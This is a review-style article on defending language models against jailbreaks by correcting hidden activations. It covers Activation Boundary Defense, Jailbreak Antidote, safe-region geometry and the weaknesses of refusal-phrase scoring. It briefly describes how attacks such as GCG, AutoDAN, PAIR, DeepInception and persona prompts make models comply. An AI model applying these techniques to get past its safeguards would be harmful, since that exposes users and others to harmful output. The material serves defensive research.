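# Pulling jailbroken activations back toward safe regions of representation space

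## Hidden states, jailbreaks and what a safe region is

Chatbot companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) defines jailbreaks as changes to a prompt that make a model give harmful responses it previously refused. Most defenses either work on the text (filtering or rewording the prompt, or checking the answer) or retrain the model.

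Since about 2024, several research groups have tried another defense that changes neither the text nor the model's weights. They check whether the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a prompt or writes an answer fall inside a region associated with safe behavior, and change them if they don't. This can work only if jailbreaks shift these numbers detectably and shifting them back changes the answer. The defender must also be able to read and overwrite the numbers, so researchers have mostly tested models with downloadable weights, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

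### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, which many papers call an activation. The notation $h_t^l$ means the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$. Each hidden state has $d$ coordinates, where $d$ depends on the model. Vicuna-7B, a chat model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and $d = 4096$, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B has $d = 1536$. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 hidden states in Vicuna-7B. Each is a point in its layer's representation space, which has 4,096 dimensions.

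Each layer takes the states from the layer below, adds something to them and passes them on. If someone overwrites a state at layer 20, every later layer computes from the new value and the model may choose a different next word, which is the effect all the defenses rely on.

Most of these methods use the hidden state at the last token. The models read from left to right, so the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, and only the state at the final position depends on the whole prompt. *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats the last-token state as a summary of how the model has understood the prompt, and finds that harmful and harmless prompts differ most at that position. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) also uses the last-token vector, at every layer.

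Two groups that both report on "the last token" may be measuring different things, because chat software wraps the user's message in a template that adds a few formatting tokens after the instruction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. At the first position, hidden states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, regardless of how the model responds, while at the second they cluster by whether the model will refuse. A harmful request that the model accepts therefore tends to sit with other harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

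The model also forms a new hidden state for every token it generates, and that state reflects the prompt and the answer so far. A defense can check the hidden state once, at the end of the prompt, or again at each generated token.

### How jailbreaks move the state

Ball and colleagues measured the movement directly, using 352 harmful prompts and 26 types of jailbreak. For each type that worked well, they took the hidden state at the last token of the instruction in a jailbreak request, subtracted the corresponding hidden state for the plain request, and averaged the difference over 282 pairs. The resulting vector describes the shift that type of jailbreak causes.

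In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across the models. Because this similarity could be a coincidence of geometry, the researchers also subtracted the vector of one jailbreak type while the model processed attacks of another type that had previously succeeded. The success rate fell substantially, and by much more than when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. This worked even with a vector from attacks that consist of gibberish, which suggests that the shift reflects more than wording or style.

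It is less clear what the shift consists of. Ball and colleagues also computed a direction that separates harmful questions from harmless rewrites of them, and in most of the models effective jailbreaks lowered the state's alignment with that direction. To that extent, the model represents the prompt as less harmful. But they found no clear relationship between how much the alignment drops and how well a jailbreak works, and removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors left them almost as similar to one another as before. A defense that monitors only harmfulness therefore probably misses part of the shift. Researchers agree that jailbreaks move the hidden states but disagree about where the states end up. Shen and colleagues place them between the harmful and harmless clusters in deeper layers.

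The attacks that recur in tests of these defenses are quite different from one another:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's own gradients to search for a suffix, usually unreadable, that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing.
- AutoDAN breeds readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- PAIR has a second language model query the target repeatedly and refine a candidate prompt.
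- DeepInception hides the request inside a fictional scene with several layers.
- Persona prompts tell the model to play a character who would be willing to comply.

Persona prompts are crude but effective. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that these prompts drew harmful responses from three models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona.

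### Estimate, detect, correct

The defenses follow one scheme. Before deployment, the defender runs the model on example prompts or answers, saves the hidden states at one or more layers and fits a region $S$ to them. At run time, the defender checks whether the current state $h$ lies in $S$. If it doesn't, the defender replaces $h$ with a state $h'$ that is in $S$, or at least closer to it, and the model continues from $h'$. In some defenses, the check is not a clearly separate step.

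The obvious choice for $h'$ is the point of $S$ nearest to $h$:

$$h' = \arg\min_{z \in S} \|z - h\|$$

This is the projection of $h$ onto $S$. It is unique when $S$ is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of $S$ stays inside $S$ (eCampusOntario textbook chapter, *Euclidean projection on a set*). If $h$ is already in $S$, projection leaves it unchanged.

The correction moves a hidden state to the nearest safe point, rather than replacing it with a typical safe state, because a hidden state carries much more than information about safety. Lu and colleagues found that the components that distinguish one persona from another account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chats, and they think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. A small correction is more likely to keep that information, which replacing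 the whole state would discard.

For a region with one flat boundary the projection has a simple closed form. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $S$ contain every state whose component along $v$ is at least some floor $\tau$, so that $S = \{z : \langle v, z\rangle \ge \tau\}$. (To compute $\langle v, z\rangle$, multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the products.) A state below the floor has to gain $\tau - \langle v, h\rangle$ along $v$. Any sideways movement would add distance without helping, so the shortest route runs straight along $v$:

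$$h' = h + \max(\tau - \langle v, h\rangle,\ 0)\, v$$

If $v$ does not have length 1, the correction must be divided by $\|v\|^2$. In code for Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, Skaf (2005) compared the corresponding formula for a ceiling with a numerical solver, and the two agreed to within a millionth. Lu and colleagues use the floor version, in slightly different notation, to keep a model's state from becoming less Assistant-like than a set minimum.

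Here is the calculation in two dimensions, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (2, 1)$ and a floor of 3. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, which is 1 short of the floor. So the correction adds $1 \times v$:

$$h' = (2, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)$$

The new component along $v$ is $0.6 \times 2.6 + 0.8 \times 1.8 = 3$, which equals the floor. The correction leaves the component at right angles to $v$, along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at 1. A state such as $(4, 2)$, whose component along $v$ is 4, is already above the floor, so the correction doesn't change it.

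The correction depends on how distance to the safe region is measured. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates instead of using straight-line distance. With the numbers above, the smallest correction by that measure keeps the first coordinate fixed and raises the second from 1 to 2.25, for a total change of 1.25. The straight-line correction changes both coordinates, for a total of $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. So for the same region, the choice of distance can determine whether the correction is spread across the coordinates or concentrated in one.

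When many flat surfaces or a curved one bound the safe region, the defender usually has no such one-line formula and has to solve or approximate an optimization problem, possibly at every token.

Projection guarantees only that $h'$ lies in $S$ at the layer where the defender intervenes. The later layers still have to turn $h'$ into words, and $S$ is itself an estimate. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves a mathematical result about its own correction, but says the result holds only to the extent that the learned boundary captures the intended safety property.

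### Correcting some inputs or pushing all of them

In an older and simpler technique, the defender finds a safety direction and adds a fixed multiple of it to the hidden state on every input, without a detection step. In Jailbreak Antidote, Shen and colleagues compute $h' = h + \alpha\, d$, where $d$ is a safety direction with most of its coordinates set to zero and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the two-dimensional example, a constant push of $1 \times v$ also takes $(2, 1)$ to $(2.6, 1.8)$. But it also moves $(4, 2)$, which is already above the floor of 3, and it raises a state with a component of 0.5 only to 1.5. A projection moves each state by exactly the amount it is short. With a constant push, the defender has to pick one strength for every state, and a strength that stops the worst attacks may be far too much for a question about cooking.

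Changing hidden states can make a model less useful. Tran and colleagues tested directional ablation, which removes the component along a fixed direction from every state, on Gemma-2-9B. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 70% to 32%, but accuracy on a mathematics test also fell, from 74.22% to 49.51%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 28% to 43.2%. On Ministral-8B the same method did almost no damage, but it didn't make attacks less successful either. Directional ablation was a baseline for the paper's own competing method, so Tran and colleagues had little incentive to tune it. The damage also isn't inevitable, since Shen and colleagues report little loss of quality when they push only about 5% of the coordinates.

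More recent work tends to correct states selectively. *NeuroArmor* (2026) describes a defense that intervenes only on states that a detector flags, moving them towards a safe reference built for each prompt. *TERM* (2026) reports an intervention on LLaMA-3.1-8B that shifts states from GCG attacks towards refusal, on average, and states from harmless prompts away from it. Adding the same vector to every state could not do both, because it would move them all in the same direction.

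### Two meanings of "safe"

The formula for projection says nothing about what $S$ should contain, and here researchers use the same word for two different things.

For Gao and colleagues, the safe region is the part of representation space occupied by harmful prompts that fail to elicit harmful answers. They plotted the hidden states of these prompts, saw that they cluster together, and named the edge of the cluster the "safety boundary". Inside it, the model recognizes harm and refuses. A jailbreak pushes the hidden state outside the boundary, so the defense pulls it back towards the states of harmful prompts that the model refuses.

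Chen et al. and Tran et al. use "safe" in a sense closer to the everyday one. They start from text labeled safe or unsafe and learn a region that contains the hidden states behind the safe text. In Tran et al.'s experiments, the label applies to the model's answer, and every token of an unsafe answer counts as an unsafe example, even tokens that are innocuous on their own. A state is safe in this sense if it leads to an acceptable answer.

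A harmful request that the model refuses should lie inside both kinds of region, and a successful jailbreak should lie outside both. A harmless question belongs inside the second kind, so a good defense based on that kind leaves it unchanged. It doesn't need to be inside the first kind, and moving it there could make the model refuse it. A defense based on the first kind therefore needs another way to spare harmless prompts, such as correcting only extreme values.

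The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* uses the first. MBZUAI, the university where four of the paper's five authors work, uses the second in its 2025 news article about the paper, *How jailbreak attacks work and a new way to stop them*, which puts benign prompts in "a kind of safe area" and harmful prompts outside it.

Even the first meaning combines recognizing harm with refusing, and a model can do one without the other. Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the hidden state along a harmfulness direction switched the model's answer from no to yes. The answer generally stayed no when they pushed along a refusal direction, although the same push makes the model refuse such instructions when they appear without the question. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the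 refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. If so, a detector that measures only harmfulness could fail to flag the state's position during such an attack, because the state is still among those of harmful prompts, which the first meaning counts as safe.

### How researchers score a defense

Some papers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. Others report the defense success rate (DSR), the share that fail. The two rates add up to 100% only if the same judge decides what counts as failure, and the judges differ a lot.

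The simplest way to judge a defense is to search the output for set phrases. Gao and colleagues count a defense as successful if the output contains any of 18 strings, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an". This is fast and reproducible, but it detects the wording of refusals rather than harm. An answer that opens with "As an experienced chemist" and then helps with a harmful request would pass as a successful defense. The test would also count nonsense, or a harmless answer with none of the strings, as a successful attack. This second error matters here because corrections to hidden states don't always produce refusals. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards the Assistant end of their axis, the models mostly still engaged with the question but steered it to a harmless answer.

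The alternative is to have a model judge the answer. Tran and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. Lu and colleagues use a general-purpose language model, which agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. That is decent, but too low to read much into a gap of one or two points between defenses. Ball and colleagues used two models as judges and also read answers themselves. One jailbreak had scored 85.51% on Qwen1.5 14B, but they found that Qwen was often just repeating the harmful question. A phrase list would probably have counted those repetitions as successes too.

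The choice of attack matters at least as much. An attack prepared beforehand against the undefended model tests whether the defense recognizes known attacks, while an adaptive attack, optimized against the defended model, tests whether the defense withstands an attacker trying to beat it. Attacks also vary in strength when the model has no defense. In tests by Tran and colleagues, nine standard attacks succeeded against Llama-2-7B without a defense 6.06% of the time on average, and one stronger method succeeded 72% of the time.

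A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure how much a defense harms performance on harmless prompts. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. GSM8K tests multi-step reasoning with grade-school math word problems. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Undefended Llama-2-7B already refuses 41.6% of the XSTest prompts, so the relevant figure is how much a defense changes the refusal rate.

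The first two tests can miss over-refusal almost entirely. Tran and colleagues tried ReFT-r1, which intervenes along a single learned direction, on Qwen2-1.5B. Refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose from 27.6% to 76.93%, while accuracy fell only slightly on MMLU, from 55.69% to 55.55%, and on GSM8K, from 24.94% to 22.92%.

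## Activation Boundary Defense: squeezing extreme coordinates

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) tries to return jailbroken activations to the region of representation space where the model refuses harmful prompts. It does this by limiting how extreme individual coordinates can get at a few layers. Gao and colleagues posted the method in December 2024 and presented it at ACL in July 2025. It needs no extra tokens or second model, and in their tests it added about a hundredth of a second per query.

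### Looking for a closed boundary

The researchers collected 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven attack methods. They ran these through Vicuna-7B and reduced the last-token states to two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points. In most layers harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, while jailbreak prompts lay largely outside the harmful cluster. Gao and colleagues concluded that a jailbreak pushes the state out of a closed region, rather than across a flat border between harmful and harmless. (Earlier groups with far fewer prompts had reached other conclusions. And overlap in a two-dimensional picture doesn't rule out a flat border in the full space.)

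To find the edge of this region, they took plain harmful prompts and shifted the hidden state at one layer by a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat u$ of length 1:

$$h' = h + r\,\hat u$$

With no shift, the DSR was over 99%. As $r$ grew the rate fell, and most of the fall happened within a narrow range, for example between $r = 10$ and $r = 20$ at layer 0. The researchers read the steep part as a sign of a boundary. They call the distance at which the DSR falls fastest the most vulnerable distance (MVD):

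$$\text{MVD} = \arg\min_r \frac{d\,\text{DSR}}{dr}$$

The derivative is negative where the DSR is falling, so its minimum marks the steepest drop. If the DSR were 95% at $r = 10$, 90% at 15, 40% at 20 and 35% at 25, the MVD would lie between 15 and 20.

In Vicuna-7B, the MVD rises with depth. Gao and colleagues infer that the safe region is smallest in the low and middle layers, so states are easiest to push out of it there and a defense should concentrate on those layers. But the rise may partly reflect scale. Hidden states in models like this usually get longer with depth, so a shift of fixed length is proportionally smaller in a deep layer than in an early one.

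A random shift is also a poor imitation of a jailbreak. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks share directions, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, with a typical component of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. A random shift of length 20 therefore moves the state only about 0.3 along the direction a jailbreak would use. So the experiment mainly measures how much noise it takes to stop the model from refusing, which could be quite different from how far an attack has to move the state.

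The boundary isn't sharp either. In one example, the researchers shifted the state at layer 1 while Vicuna-7B processed a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The model refused at $r = 5$, complied at $r = 30$, refused again at $r = 80$, and began a slide presentation on the subject at $r = 100$. Gao and colleagues call the boundary "implicit" because a large shift doesn't always stop the model from refusing.

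### The clamp

None of these measured distances enters the defense. Gao and colleagues consider the boundary too hard to measure directly, so they substitute a simpler rule: a state counts as inside if every coordinate lies in a normal range. ABD then adjusts each selected coordinate $x$ separately:

$$x' = \alpha \tanh(\beta(x - \mu)) + \mu$$

The output of $\tanh$ is almost equal to its input near zero and levels off at 1 or −1 far from zero, so the corrected coordinate always stays within $\alpha$ of $\mu$. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon the curve levels off. The center $\mu$ is the mean coordinate at that layer, which the researchers computed from 400 prompts in AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests.

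In the paper's notation, $\mu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary by layer but not by coordinate. If the defender clamps every coordinate, the safe region is a cube with sides of length $2\alpha$, centered on the point whose coordinates all equal $\mu$. This cube roughly approximates the harmful cluster, whose mean and spread could differ a lot between coordinates.

The researchers justify the symmetric curve by noting that coordinate values at each layer roughly follow a normal distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and normal distributions was below 0.09 at every layer, where 0 means the two are identical. But this statistic depends mostly on typical values, while the clamp targets the rare extreme ones.

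With $\mu = 0$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes $2\tanh(0.25) \approx 0.49$, so it hardly changes, while a coordinate of 6 shrinks to $2\tanh(3) \approx 1.99$. One of Gao and colleagues' design principles is that the function should leave ordinary values alone.

Whether it does so depends on the slope of the curve at the mean:

$$\left.\frac{dx'}{dx}\right|_{x=\mu} = \alpha\beta$$

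Close to the mean, the clamp multiplies a coordinate's distance from $\mu$ by $\alpha\beta$. Ordinary values survive only if that product is near 1, as it is in the example. Other settings give quite different results (all with $\mu = 0$):

| Original coordinate | $\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.5$ (slope 1) | $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ (slope 0.5) | $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ (slope 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
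| 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Gao and colleagues start their parameter search from the middle setting. It roughly halves every small value, so the clamp initially shrinks ordinary coordinates too.

They write that a larger $\beta$ widens the range of values the function leaves nearly unchanged, but this is also only partly right. It holds for a fixed $\alpha$ while $\alpha\beta$ is below 1, because raising $\beta$ then brings the slope closer to 1. Once $\alpha\beta$ exceeds 1, the clamp enlarges small values, as in the right-hand column. If the defender keeps $\alpha\beta$ at 1, a larger $\beta$ narrows the range, because the change stays below 10% only up to a distance of about $0.55/\beta$ from the mean.

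Even with the right slope, the clamp differs from projection. Projecting onto a cube with $\alpha = 2$ would leave a coordinate of 1.5 unchanged, while the tanh curve with $\beta = 0.5$ moves it to 1.27. Gao and colleagues chose a smooth curve because they worried that rigid limits would disrupt the model, but the curve also moves some states already inside the region. ABD has no separate detection step to prevent this, so harmless prompts pass through the same function as attacks.

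### Choosing layers and strengths

The defender must choose which layers to clamp, what $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to use at each, and what share $k$ of the coordinates to include. The researchers automate these choices with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next setting. Their variant divides past settings into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups and estimates how settings are distributed in each. It then favors candidates that are common in the higher-scoring group and rare in the lower-scoring one.

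Each setting gets the score

$$J = w \cdot \text{DSR} + (1-w)\left(1 - \frac{\text{number of clamped layers}}{L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the model and $w$ is 0.8 in the published version. For a 32-layer model, clamping one more layer costs $0.2/32 = 0.00625$. It improves the score only if it raises the DSR by at least 0.8 percentage points.

The score has no term for harmless prompts, so a setting that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly on defense. The only penalty is for the number of clamped layers. Within a clamped layer, a harsher $\alpha$ or a larger $k$ doesn't lower the score. Damage to ordinary answers therefore has to be measured afterwards in separate tests.

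The search also uses only one kind of attack, GCG-Universal, a version of GCG that appends one shared suffix to every prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to the same 400 AdvBench prompts for tuning and generated the suffix with a single optimization step. In a later test, undefended Vicuna-7B blocked 87.5% of GCG-Universal attacks, so this is a fairly weak attack to tune against. In their ethics statement, they say they plan to explore tuning with random input changes instead of a particular jailbreak.

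An experiment with different values of $w$ suggests that the outcome of the search is rather noisy. Without ABD, Vicuna-7B refused 96% of plain harmful requests. With ABD, it refused 100% when $w$ was 0.2 or 0.8, but only 86%, less than without the defense, when $w$ was 0.5 or 1. There is no obvious reason for the refusal rate to alternate like this as $w$ rises.

The search selected layers including 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that low and middle layers matter most, but the evidence is weak because the search begins with only layers 2 and 12 switched on. In Llama-2-7B, it therefore selected the layers it started with. In Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers, it selected nine. The researchers count six of these as early or intermediate, but the six include layers 26 and 29.

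### Results by attack

In the abstract, Gao and colleagues report an average defense success rate (DSR) of over 98% against various attacks. In its news article, MBZUAI reports that the defense stopped 98% of attacks. The main test, on 50 AdvBench requests, supports the 98% figure for Llama-2 but not for Vicuna-7B. The table also includes SafeDecoding, a rival defense that uses a specially tuned copy of the model to make refusal wording more likely.

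| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defense | Vicuna-7B, ABD | Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding | Llama-2, no defense | Llama-2, ABD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 94% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 98% | 74% | 100% |
| Average | 12.5% | 69.5% | 92.5% | 73.5% | 98% |

On Vicuna-7B, ABD raises the average from 12.5% to 69.5% and stops every GCG attack. It is weaker against the readable prompts of AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception than against GCG's gibberish suffixes, perhaps partly because it was tuned only on GCG suffixes.

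The larger test on Vicuna-7B covers all of AdvBench and six attacks. ABD scores over 97% on four of them (GCG, GCG-Universal, AdvPrompter and COLD-Suffix), 91.51% on PAIR and 20.77% on AutoDAN. The reported average of 86.52% includes harmful requests without any attack. The six attacks alone average 84.3%, compared with 44.2% for the undefended model. This test is less independent than the smaller one, because 400 of AdvBench's 520 requests had already been used for tuning.

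For AutoDAN, the two tests differ more than Gao and colleagues suggest when they describe the larger one as consistent with the smaller. The larger test's 20.77% is less than half the smaller test's 44%, and a sample of 50 prompts would rarely produce a gap that size by chance. The 100% on Llama-2 is also weak evidence for ABD, because the undefended model already blocked 98% of AutoDAN attacks. AutoDAN did work on the other two models they tested, and there ABD raised the DSR from 14% to 36% in Qwen-1.5-0.5B and from 14% to 74% in Vicuna-13B.

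For GCG on the Qwen model, Gao and colleagues report 98.74% in the main text but 89.74% in the appendix. The lower figure is probably correct. The undefended model's 6.84% corresponds to 8 out of 117 prompts, and 89.74% to 105 out of 117, but no whole number out of 117 gives 98.74%.

ABD did no visible damage to Vicuna-7B's answers and barely slowed the model. The researchers used Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 varied instructions, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality. The average score was 3.279 without a defense and 3.332 with ABD. The average time per query rose from 2.291 to 2.302 seconds.

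Intention Analysis, a defense in which the model first identifies the purpose of a request, blocked every attack on Vicuna-7B in the main test, but its Just-Eval score was only 2.686 and it took 4.284 seconds per query. SafeDecoding matched or exceeded ABD on every attack in the table, with a Just-Eval score of 3.245 and a time of 2.239 seconds per query. Unlike ABD, however, it requires training and storing an adapter for the model, which is its main disadvantage.

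### How far to trust the refusal counts

The DSR figures all come from searching for refusal phrases in answers of at most 128 tokens. Such a search seems more likely to count a failed attack as a success than the reverse. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labeled 100 answers to AdvBench requests. A phrase-based judge matched their majority verdict on only 62 answers, counting 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes and 13.2% of the successful attacks as failures. GPT-4 matched the verdict on 92.

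In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusals, successful attacks, and answers that are irrelevant, too vague to help, or factually wrong. A list of refusal phrases would normally count the last three as successes. They tested 200 AdvBench requests with attacks including PAIR and DeepInception, on models including a later version of Vicuna-7B, and found that phrase matching correlated poorly with human judgment.

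If ABD's answers resemble those in these studies, ABD may stop more attacks than reported, including AutoDAN attacks, because some attacks that the phrase list counts as successful may have produced only useless text. The size of this effect for ABD is unclear, since a clamp changes how the model writes and could change the mix of errors. The effect is unlikely to explain most of the 79% of AutoDAN attacks that the larger test counts as successful.

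### Inside the region and still jailbroken

Gao and colleagues also checked directly whether ABD returns jailbroken states to the harmful cluster. At each layer, they computed a ball that contains the hidden states of 80% of their 8,556 harmful prompts. The inclusion ratio is the share of jailbreak states that fall inside that ball:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of jailbreak states with } \|h - c\| \le R}{\text{number of jailbreak states}}$$

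Here $c$ is the center of the ball and $R$ is its radius. The ratio was below 0.4 for various jailbreaks without ABD, but with ABD it was 1 for every type tested.

The researchers present this as evidence that ABD works as intended. But AutoDAN is one of those types, and about 79% of AutoDAN attacks still succeeded in the larger test on the same model. On this measure the correction moved every state inside the ball, so a state can be there without leading to a refusal.

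The model can probably also refuse a prompt whose activation lies outside the ball. The ball is built to exclude 20% of the harmful prompts, yet the undefended model refused over 99% of harmful prompts in the random-shift experiment. If that rate is typical of the full set, the model refuses nearly all of the excluded 20%. So whether an activation lies inside or outside the ball is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse.

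A likely reason is that whether a state lies inside a ball depends only on its distance from the center, not its direction, and a clamp can reduce that distance without changing much else. In two dimensions, with $\mu = 0$ and the starting values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the clamp moves the state $(3, 4)$ to about $(0.91, 0.96)$ and the opposite state $(-3, -4)$ to about $(-0.91, -0.96)$. Their distance from the origin falls from 5 to about 1.32, which puts both inside a ball of radius 2 around it, although they still point in opposite directions.

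Llama-2 and Vicuna rescale each hidden state to a standard size before a layer processes it, so shrinking all the coordinates by the same factor can move a state into the ball while barely changing the next layer's input. The actual clamp also changes the proportions between coordinates, which is presumably why it stops so many of the other attacks. But the inclusion ratio doesn't show whether a state has come to resemble a refused prompt or has merely shrunk.

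Harmless prompts would make a useful control. Gao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless states overlap in the low and middle layers, so the ball may contain many harmless prompts that the model answers normally. If it does, moving a jailbreak into the ball is unlikely to make the model refuse, and an attack may succeed without leaving the ball.

### Weakly aligned models and long conversations

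The researchers acknowledge that ABD works less well on models with little safety training. It relies on the model to refuse once the state is back in the right region, because it adds no knowledge of what is harmful. They suggest that weakly aligned models have unclear boundaries, which makes good clamp settings harder to find. Lang Gao, the lead author, told MBZUAI that ABD won't perform well on a model that has no safety mechanisms.

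The results fit this explanation. In the main test, ABD cut successful attacks by about 92% on Llama-2, which had specific safety training, and by about 65% on Vicuna-7B, which had none beyond what it inherited from Llama. The comparison covers only two models, so other differences between them could also explain the gap.

Gao and colleagues tested only single prompts, although an attacker can spread a request over several turns. They proposed but did not test computing $\mu$ from the earlier turns, tightening the clamp when a conversation becomes suspicious, and carrying the limits over from one turn to the next.

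The models tested are also old and small. Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and Qwen-1.5 from early 2024, and the largest model has 13 billion parameters. ABD depends on the model's own safety training, so it might work better on newer models that have had more of it, but these experiments didn't test that.

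## Jailbreak Antidote and JBShield: shifting a few coordinates or concepts

Activation Boundary Defense limits how far each coordinate can move from a mean, without using a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Jailbreak Antidote and JBShield both start from such directions. Jailbreak Antidote adds the same vector to the hidden state on every prompt, while JBShield shifts the state only when it detects an attack.

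### Building the safety direction

Shen and colleagues, who presented Jailbreak Antidote at ICLR in 2025, compute their vector from harmless and plain harmful prompts. They include no jailbreaks, and they take the prompts from a different dataset than their test. They run the model on each prompt, save the last-token state at selected layers, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. With $n$ saved states $h_i$ and mean $\bar h$, the covariance matrix at a layer is

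$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

The safety direction $d$ is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length 1.

Most entries of $d$ are small and a few are large, so Jailbreak Antidote keeps the 5% with the largest absolute values, about 205 entries in a model with 4,096 coordinates, and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies this masked direction by the strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the last-token state at each selected layer. For example, if $d = (0.7, -0.1, 0.7, 0.1)$, keeping half the entries and setting $\alpha = 2$ adds $(1.4, 0, 1.4, 0)$ to each of these states.

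The strength $\alpha$ has to be set for each model. Shen and colleagues looked for the range in which each model still wrote coherent text and tried 20 values within it. The range ran from −0.6 to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and from −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B, so a value that has little effect on one model can make another incoherent. A positive $\alpha$ moves the model's states towards those of harmful prompts that it refuses, while a negative one makes the model more compliant.

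The method requires very little compute. Calculating the direction took less than a minute for models of up to 8 billion parameters and just over five minutes for Llama-3-70B. At run time, the defense performs one addition per selected layer.

### Why the first component may not track safety

PCA doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless". It finds the direction of greatest variation in the pooled prompts, whatever causes the variation. For two groups of equal size with means $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ and average within-group covariance $W$,

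$$C = W + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_h - \mu_b)(\mu_h - \mu_b)^\top$$

The first component follows the difference between the groups only if the variance between groups is large enough compared with the variance within them. Suppose the group means are 2 apart along one axis, where the variance within each group is 0.5. The total variance along that axis is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. If prompt length causes a variance of 3 along another axis, PCA picks the length axis, which carries no information about harm.

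This could easily happen in early layers. Shen and colleagues' plots of Llama-3.1-8B show harmful and harmless prompts mixed at layer 4 and separating only in deeper layers. The best evidence that their directions do track refusal, at least in combination, is that adding them makes models refuse more.

The sign of $d$ is a separate problem, because if $d$ is an eigenvector, so is $-d$, and software may return either. The defender must therefore check the sign, for example by confirming that harmful prompts have the larger average component along $d$. The published equations omit this check, but with the wrong sign the defense would work as an attack. Subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one would avoid both problems, since it uses the labels and gives a direction with a definite sign.

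### Results on nine models, or perhaps eight

The main experiment tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters against ten jailbreak methods, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The researchers mostly reused attack prompts that had succeeded in earlier studies. Llama-3-70B rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so some seriously harmful answers may have counted as successful defenses.

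Jailbreak Antidote measures usefulness by having the same judge compare the defended and undefended model's answers to the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval. A win rate of 50% means the judge saw no overall difference. The table compares Jailbreak Antidote with SemanticSmoothLLM, which rewords the prompt several times and combines the results.

| Model | DSR, no defense | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, SemanticSmoothLLM | Win rate, SemanticSmoothLLM |
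| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5% | 83.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0% | 88.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3% | 95.5% | 51.6% | 81.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 79.6% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% | 33.9% |
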